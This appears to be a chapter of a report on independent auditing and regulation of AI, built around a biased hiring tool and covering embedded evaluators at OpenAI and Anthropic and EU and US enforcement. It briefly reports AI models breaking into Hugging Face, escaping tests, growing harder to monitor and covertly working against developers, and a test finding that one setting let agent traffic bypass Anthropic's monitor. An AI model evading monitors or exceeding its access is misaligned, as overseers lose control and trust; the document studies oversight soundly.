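This argument is convincing for a developer with dozens of models, some of them secret. But a company-wide opinion costs more and covers so much that it could become vague, whereas another tester can repeat a narrow test and get a comparable result. Brundage and colleagues also leave out companies that only build on other people's models. The hiring vendor has forty staff and one product, so the retailer could learn most of what it needs from a thorough test of that product.

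### What a clean report on the model leaves out

Suppose the developer's model has passed a Level 1 audit, and the vendor shows the retailer the public summary. The auditor probably looked for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Those findings are useful, but the retailer wants to know whether the tool is fair to its applicants.

Now suppose the auditor did test for unequal treatment. On a scale of 100, the model gives people with a missing year 3 points less than equally qualified candidates, and the auditor's standard tolerates differences of up to 5. The report is clean. The vendor's scoring rules then double the weight of the model's rating, which turns 3 points into 6. Say that other candidates' scores spread evenly from 40 to 60, so those of equally qualified carers spread evenly from 34 to 54. The result depends on the retailer's cut-off:

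| Retailer's cut-off | Other candidates who pass | Carers who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 70% |
| 50 | 50% | 20% |
| 54 | 30% | None |

The auditor made no mistake, and the model is the same in every row. The vendor set the weights, but the retailer chose the cut-off, so a report on the model alone could not have contained these figures. It also could not have shown how long the recruiter spends on each rejection.

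The retailer needs an evaluation of the complete tool, with its own settings and CVs like those of its applicants. It also needs someone to verify that the tool runs the version of the model that the auditor tested. The report on the model would still save the retailer's assessor from repeating the tests for general weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues go further and argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if the model has been audited too.

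### When a finding expires

Suppose an assessor tests the complete hiring tool on 1 March, with version 12 of the model, and finds that carers do as well as other applicants. On 2 March the vendor switches to version 13. The report is still true of version 12, but the tool no longer uses that version.

Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or lose status when one of them changes. They would also time checks to match the pace of change. Auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year and again after a major release or serious incident, and use automatic monitoring for settings and behaviour that can change daily. The hiring vendor could run the same thousand pairs of CVs through its tool every night and alert the retailer if the average difference moved by more than a point.

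There is no consensus on how large a change should cancel a finding. If every small edit cancelled it, the tool would rarely have a valid report, and the vendor would have a reason to put off improvements. But the vendor could rewrite its scoring rules and keep using the old report if only a new model cancelled the finding. Under the AI Act, a conformity assessment lasts until a substantial modification. For a hiring tool, the vendor is the first to judge whether its own change is substantial.

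A finding about one system can also expire when another system changes. In Schnurr's hospital, where one vendor's recalibration weakened another vendor's alarm, a report on the alarm should have listed the first system's scores among its conditions. By contrast, a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 concerns procedures, which change slowly, so it can remain valid through five versions of a model that the certifier never tested.

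### Should a careless assurer pay?

Suppose an assurer did test the hiring tool for the effect of a missing year, but misread the results and reported no difference. The retailer bought the tool because of that report, later paid $2 million to rejected carers, and would now like the assurer to pay part of that sum.

There is a good case for making the assurer liable. It sells an opinion that other people can rely on, and if it faces no penalty for carelessness, the quickest and cheapest assurers will win the business. Brundage and colleagues include liability among the pressures that can keep auditors rigorous.

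Assurers usually have far less money than developers, and a single model can affect millions of people. An assurer that could lose everything over one engagement might sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems, which most need an outside check. It may also fear that the company it examined will sue if an honest but critical report hurts sales or the share price. Independent researchers can also lose their accounts, because a realistic safety test may look like the misuse that a developer's terms forbid.

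Brundage and colleagues therefore propose safe harbours, which would protect testers from legal action if they acted in good faith, followed disclosed rules, reported flaws responsibly and did not misuse sensitive information. Testers might have to prove afterwards that they had met these conditions. Developers could offer much of this protection now by promising not to sue or suspend people who test their models responsibly, as software companies often do for people who report security flaws.

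Critics can reply that a broad safe harbour leaves a liability gap, a danger Brundage and colleagues take seriously. Suppose the rejected carers must prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care. The retailer and the vendor both answer that they relied on a respected assurer, and the assurer points to its safe harbour. A careless test and a faulty tool have harmed the carers, but nobody compensates them. The gap would widen if the law also shielded developers from liability in return for submitting to audits, as some have proposed. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

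Much of the conflict disappears if the law treats criticism and approval differently. An assurer that honestly reports a fault needs protection from the company it criticised, but the law can still hold an assurer liable to customers who relied on its careless approval of a faulty tool. A cap could keep that liability affordable. If the fee were $400,000 and liability were capped at five times the fee, an insured assurer could cover the retailer's $2 million loss. It could not also cover similar losses at the vendor's other customers, so the companies that made and sold the tool would have to remain liable too.

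## How independent is an auditor whom the developer chooses?

An auditor can miss a fault in the hiring tool through carelessness, but it may also have a business reason not to find one. Suppose the vendor approaches three audit firms and hires the most accommodating. The vendor pays the bill, decides which records the auditor sees and has a say in what the auditor publishes. A harsh report could cost the auditor next year's fee, and other vendors would hear about it. The retailer and the rejected applicant need a harsh report if the tool has serious faults, but they have no part in these decisions.

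A developer's control over an audit can distort it even if everyone is honest. Brundage and colleagues note that developers of the leading models usually give outside assessors access under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can strongly influence the audit's timing, scope and publication. Even a scrupulous auditor may therefore examine only the parts of the company that the developer is willing to show.

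### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this arrangement for 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random. The other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

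Several things changed at once for the 233 factories. The researchers assigned auditors to them at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team revisited a random sample of the factories and repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when the true figure was about 59%. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. Factories also polluted less in response to the new arrangement.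 Their pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a moderate amount compared with the usual differences between factories, and most of the fall came from the heaviest polluters.

The researchers tested the changes together, so they can't say how much random assignment would have achieved alone. The changes might work better in combination. Suppose an auditor would lose a repeat contract worth $400,000 by reporting honestly, and re-checkers examine one audit in five and always catch a lie. Honesty would be more profitable only if the penalty for lying exceeded $2 million. If a central body assigned the next contract by lot, the auditor would gain nothing by lying, and a much smaller penalty would be enough.

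The lesson applies fairly directly to the hiring tool, because a second team could run the same thousand pairs of CVs through it and compare the results with the auditor's. It is harder to apply to a frontier model developer. Two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model is inclined to deceive its developer, so a re-check wouldn't easily show whether the first report was lenient or just reflected a different judgment. Gujarat also had many auditors who could do the same job, and a regulator that could act on their reports. The experiment is good evidence that auditors favor whoever picks and pays them, but we shouldn't treat its 80% figure as a forecast for AI.

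### Hiring audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. An auditor doesn't count as independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or if it has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor.

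The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, and it covers only sex, race and ethnicity. An audit would therefore detect the penalty for a missing year only indirectly, if more women than men had taken time off to care for someone.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. A retailer whose recruiter spends four seconds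 on each CV could still conclude that the recruiter makes the decision, and publish nothing.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find offenders. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. Applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know exists, and three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline didn't reach the right department. The department also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

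New York's independence rules were reasonable, but they covered only the auditors that employers decided to hire. New York State's re-check also revealed much more than the city's original check, as re-checking did in Gujarat.

### The September pledges

Meanwhile, the largest AI developers were experimenting with closer scrutiny by embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) traces the practice to March 2026, when one person from the non-profit METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic so that the monitor never checked it. METR thought some of the flaws would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

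In July and August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. The evaluators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had agreed to two days, but OpenAI allowed further visits so they could clear up questions in their draft.

The companies then promised much more access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team and giving it ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman followed on 12 September, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed support in more general terms.

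A promise of employee-like access leaves a lot open, since a company's employees don't all have the same access. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out five conditions, in a letter with more than 100 signatories:

1. Evaluators keep editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. The company doesn't own or govern them, does no other significant business with them and never makes payment depend on their findings.
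2. Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise, which are free to disagree publicly.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak to the board without a filter. The company can ask only for time-limited redactions that protect such things as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. The company can't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive them.
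5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Several signatories lead organisations that could expect to do this work, so they would benefit from generous terms. But most of the conditions would also protect the public, and the fourth addresses the incentive that distorted the audits in Gujarat.

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, published their paper three days later. They divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms, what they publish, and to whom they take serious concerns. They recommend continuous assessment, partly because a developer that decides when to invite evaluators may invite them when it expects good results.

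Another option is an exit clause, which would let the developer block a report as long as the public learned that the assessment had happened. That disclosure would limit the harm of blocking a report. If a developer hosted five assessments and readers could find only two reports, they would at least know to ask about the other three. Without the disclosure, they would see two good reports and not know that there had been other assessments.

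On 22 September OpenAI published its own principles for safety assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted assessors to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions, but also wanted developers to have time to fix problems before publication and a right to request redactions. A delay for repairs is reasonable when early publication would help attackers. The assessor's report should still say that the fault existed and for how long, or readers will learn only about the system's condition after the repair.

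### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them, and events at OpenAI soon gave employees a reason to be cautious. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three people who worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

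The two sides disagree about why the three were dismissed. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct. In a later statement, which Chan (2026) quotes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published the details.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, which he considered his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter of 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns to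 the press about OpenAI's ability to monitor its latest model. They also feared that the company would use their dismissal to end METR's work or restrict outside auditors.

The public evidence doesn't establish why METR's contact at OpenAI lost his job. He says it was for talking to METR, but companies do dismiss people for mishandling confidential information, and an employer may have good reasons not to publish the details. Whatever the reason, an engineer who has heard his account may well keep quiet when an evaluator asks what worries her. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators, with a promise not to punish anyone who follows it, would protect both her and the company.

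### The November agreements

OpenAI did not drop METR, despite fears that it would. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

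The table compares the agreements with GovAI's recommendations. The terms differ between organisations, and those of Apollo and Transluce are the best documented.

| Design question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what agents can do, and model alignment | A defined task for each organisation, mainly on alignment and monitoring |
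| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents, with access equal to that of comparable employees | Selected models, data and documents; restricted contact with staff |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Transluce for six weeks, Apollo for four months |
| When do they come? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | At agreed times; Transluce and OpenAI intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 |
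| On what terms? | Agreed access rights, security rules, independence and legal protection | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on its requests for more access |
| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least quarterly, with narrow redactions | Reports after redaction; nothing from Transluce on internal-only models |
| Where do they take concerns? | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually government | For Transluce, OpenAI's executives and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

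OpenAI argues that the access is unusually deep and that the programme is only beginning. It told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation yet exist and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said assessors would see some of the most sensitive tools and models that its researchers use.

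Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its evaluators' access is "not comparable" to an employee's. They will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". That phrase could cover almost everything an embedded evaluator learns, since embedding is meant to reveal what isn't public. Transluce can say publicly if redactions affected its conclusions, and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

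The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seems the most damaging term, because no other outsider can test those models. The board's safety committee will get the full findings. If the committee is willing to act, OpenAI's managers will have what Bovens calls a forum to answer to, but that forum is part of the same organisation.

Apollo's case shows how weak an evaluator's bargaining position can be. On 29 September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful testing required the same access as an employee. Seven weeks later, Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access". Some access was presumably better than none, and Apollo secured the right to explain its conditions and limitations publicly.

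Apollo can publish what its staff learn in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the conditions quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This protects OpenAI from rumours, but an engineer's warning about a missing safety test may stay out of the report unless her employer confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

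NPR reports that Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. After the dismissals, an employee might reasonably hesitate to have her name put forward.

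Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's willingness to act without being compelled, but he too concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on outside evaluation, and didn't mention the promise.

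The critics are right about the pledge, at least for now, and Transluce's own description of its access strongly supports them. The agreements do better on some of the Forum's other conditions. OpenAI has invited four organisations with different expertise, and outsiders can judge the restrictions because the terms are published.

### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic has come closer to giving evaluators employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started working with the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and office space.

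The publication terms are also stronger. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. In early November METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR reports that the assessment alarmed some people in the field, and a company with a veto might have been tempted to block it.

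Anthropic's other large arrangement raises more doubts. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 the two companies had announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's models to corporate customers. That partnership looks like the other significant business that the Forum's first condition rules out. Accenture may do excellent technical work, but a favourable report from METR deserves more weight than one from Accenture.

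OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire raises a similar concern. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but the prospect of such a sale could influence an evaluator more than any audit fee.

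In all these arrangements, the developer still picked the evaluator. Transluce accepts no support from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace, which removes the usual incentive to please a paying client. But it hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access, which OpenAI must approve. An evaluator that needs a developer's invitation to study frontier models has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, even if it is unpaid.

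### Who should choose and pay?

Anthropic acknowledged in September that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. The main proposals change who pays the auditor, who chooses it, or both, and they solve different parts of the problem.

Random assignment would take the choice of auditor away from the developer. It would suit hiring tools, because there are many vendors and the tests are fairly easy to standardise. A city could keep a list of qualified auditors, draw one for each vendor and send a second auditor to repeat a fifth of the tests. For frontier developers, a pure lottery might send a specialist in biological weapons to examine a company's monitoring software. A public body could instead draw from the few organisations qualified for each task, and let the developer object only on grounds of security or a conflict of interest.

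Developers could also pool the fees they pay for evaluations. If ten developers each paid $3 million a year into a common fund, the fund could spend $30 million a year on evaluations, and no evaluator's income would depend on pleasing a particular company. The developers as a group might still press for more lenient evaluations, so they shouldn't control the fund. A levy set by law would be safer than voluntary contributions, which a company could withdraw after a bad report.

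An insurer has a better reason than the developer to want the truth, because it pays if the developer's system causes an insured loss. It might refuse cover, or charge more, until an evaluator of its choosing had examined the system. But it cares mainly about claims it will have to pay. A job applicant who never learns why she was rejected won't make a claim, and a policy with a $50 million limit gives the insurer little reason to worry about a catastrophe's losses above that amount. Insurers could help make vendors of hiring systems more careful, but they are a weak safeguard against rare disasters.

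The state could also send its own inspectors. Charnock and colleagues point to American nuclear plants, where the regulator stations at least two resident inspectors, and to the largest banks, where examiners maintain a continuous presence. A public inspector can return without the company's invitation. But inspectors who understand frontier models are hard to find when the companies can pay them far more, and a government that buys a developer's models may itself prefer a lenient report.

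Evaluators who share an office for a long time with the people they assess may come to see things their way. Regular rotation would help, though every newcomer would have to learn the company's systems. A cooling-off period, during which an evaluator can't take a job with the company they assessed, reduces the temptation to please a potential employer. OpenAI lists cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures among its protocols. Such rules make recruitment harder in a field with few experts, and they don't stop a company from buying the whole evaluation firm. A ban on such acquisitions for a year after an assessment would address this.

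### Inspecting the auditors

In the United States, listed companies choose their own financial auditors, but a separate board inspects the auditors' work. Congress created this board, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), in 2002 after the collapse of Enron. Its inspectors review a selection of each firm's audits, checking the working papers to see whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. It gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies and brokers, and the US securities regulator approves its standards.

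Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation and so give evaluators something to fear besides losing a client. But the PCAOB's findings suggest that this shouldn't be the only remedy. In 2023 its inspectors found that about 46% of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, and in 2024 about 39%. The inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so these figures overstate the problem across the profession, but they are high for an industry that has had an inspector for two decades.

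An inspector of AI evaluators would also have a harder time getting their notes. A financial auditor keeps its working papers, so the PCAOB can ask for them years later. An embedded evaluator may work on the developer's laptop, in the developer's office, under rules that limit what it can copy or take away. If the notes stay with the developer, the inspector needs the developer's permission to check whether the evaluator did its job. Any agreement for an embedded assessment should therefore require the developer to preserve the notes for a fixed period and open them to the inspector.

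## What can a regulator see and compel?

An embedded evaluator sees only what its agreement with the developer allows. A regulator with legal powers doesn't need the developer's consent, but those powers vary widely from place to place. The four that matter most here are the powers to require reports about a system and its failures, to inspect it, to order a change or a withdrawal, and to punish. A regulator usually needs several of them at once. If it can fine the hiring vendor but can't look at its records, it has to wait for complaints, as New York City did.

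| Regulator | Be told | Inspect | Order a change or withdrawal | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU's AI Office, for general-purpose models | Documents on request; serious incidents involving the riskiest models | Yes, including the model itself | Yes | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| National authorities in the EU, for tools such as the hiring tool | Documents, logs and serious incidents | Yes, with source code as a last resort | Yes | The same maximum for most breaches, but the lower figure for small firms |
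| California, for large developers of the most powerful models | Published safety plans; serious incidents | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| US federal government, for the most powerful models | By voluntary agreement | By voluntary agreement | Through export controls | Through export controls |
| UK's Financial Conduct Authority, for financial firms | Anything it would reasonably expect to hear about | Yes | Yes | Unlimited fines; bans on individuals |

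### The AI Office and the national authorities

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. The Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) lists its powers in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and get access to it (Article 92), order corrections (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It can also have a model taken off the market. Refusing a request for information can lead to a fine, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

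The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Above that, the percentage limit applies, so a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

The amendments of July 2026 also put the AI Office in charge of any AI system whose provider made the underlying model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The AI Office receives the incident reports for these systems, can inspect them remotely or on site, and can recover its costs when it establishes a breach. If the model developer sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool. In the running example, a separate vendor sells the tool, so a national authority would supervise the tool and the AI Office would supervise the model. A national inspector who suspected that the model was marking down carers would have to ask the AI Office for help.

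The vendor can bring problems to the AI Office too. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel for companies that build on another company's model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules. A small vendor that can't get proper documentation from a large developer can therefore report it as well as rely on their contract, although the vendor may hesitate to report a supplier it can't replace.

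### Who must report an incident?

Article 55 is one of the Act's two main rules on reporting serious incidents. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice for model developers sets deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the code and Meta hasn't, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Developers that don't sign must still comply with Article 55.

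Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened, normally within fifteen days of learning about it. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If the hiring tool's treatment of carers amounted to unlawful sex discrimination, the vendor might have to report it even though nobody was physically hurt.

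Both rules depend on the company noticing the problem. The fifteen days don't start until the vendor knows of the incident, so a vendor that never compares carers' scores with other people's may never have anything to report. This rewards the deliberate ignorance that Reed and colleagues expected.

Officials may learn of even a major AI incident indirectly. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic informed EU officials that their models had been involved in unauthorised cyber activity. But 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's case from a company blog post. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI published the post before it informed officials.

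### Four months of enforcement

On 24 August the AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

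In November the Commission asked for more information: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By 6 December it was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Office had not publicly fined a developer or ordered one to change a model.

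Four months is short for a case that could end in a fine of over a billion euros. But developers release new models every few months, so hardly anyone may still be using the model by the time the Office finishes investigating it. The companies could also argue that the Act doesn't apply. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model that escapes from a test. If it doesn't, the Office could have strong powers over models on the market but weak powers over earlier experiments.

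The Office also has few staff. In July it had 145, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed adding 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of the research organisation SaferAI told Soares that the Office's staff should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That is sensible, but even for those developers, the Office relies largely on what they report about themselves. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, calls for the capacity to check developers' claims on matters such as computing power and test results.

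The position is worse for the hiring tool. Each member state had to notify the Commission of a single contact point for market surveillance by August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's think tank. Even a country that has named one may employ nobody who knows how to examine a scoring model. Postponing the high-risk rules gives the remaining countries until December 2027 to catch up.

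### Two American states

No federal statute gives an American agency powers like the AI Office's. The closest state law is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a developer must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. It must tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within fifteen days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It must also send the office summaries of its risk assessments for models that only its own staff use. This last requirement is unusual, since most rules begin to apply when a model goes on sale.

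Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its published plan. But the developer writes that plan, and the law doesn't let the state inspect a model or order its withdrawal. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be trivial for a company with revenue of $40 billion, which could be fined about $1.2 billion under the EU's rules. SB 53 is mainly useful because it puts information on the record for journalists, investors and courts to use.

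New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, such state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state's statute. At the end of September 2026 Congress was at an impasse, and states were still legislating on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

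### Licensing or cooperation?

A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what technology can go to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

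On the other reading, companies are cooperating voluntarily. No statute requires them to hand over a model for testing, so a developer that declined would break no rule. Companies also have their own reasons to accept, since government testers may know about threats that a company doesn't, and a developer would rather hear about a dangerous flaw before release than after.

The licensing interpretation seems closer to how a developer would see its choices. A company that refuses early access knows what happened to Anthropic and can't be sure the Commerce Department won't do the same again. A proper licence would at least have published conditions, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal.

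Companies and the public can't even compare the system with those standards, because the administration hasn't published it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finalised the testing framework in August without releasing it. They were still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train its model to pass them, but that doesn't justify hiding who decides, how long they have, or what happens to a model that fails.

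### The White House Accord

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking, submit to outside evaluation, and have an independent board committee review their progress. Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce these promises, which Trump called "morally binding".

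The original text had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company must form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have convened the board committee.

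Deadlines are an improvement because they let people say publicly that a company is late. But a company can meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract on 31 December, since the auditor has no deadline for finishing the work. The company also still chooses its own auditor.

A voluntary promise can gain some legal force if the company repeats it to customers, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. But Duball points out that Trump left the commission off his list of agencies that would deal with bad actors.

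### A named person in British finance

The powers described so far apply to companies rather than individuals. After the 2008 financial crisis, British politicians were frustrated that bank executives could say they hadn't known what their staff were doing, and that hardly any were penalised. This led to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

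Under the regime, each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks the rules in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator has to prove the failure, so the firm's breach alone isn't enough to penalize the manager.

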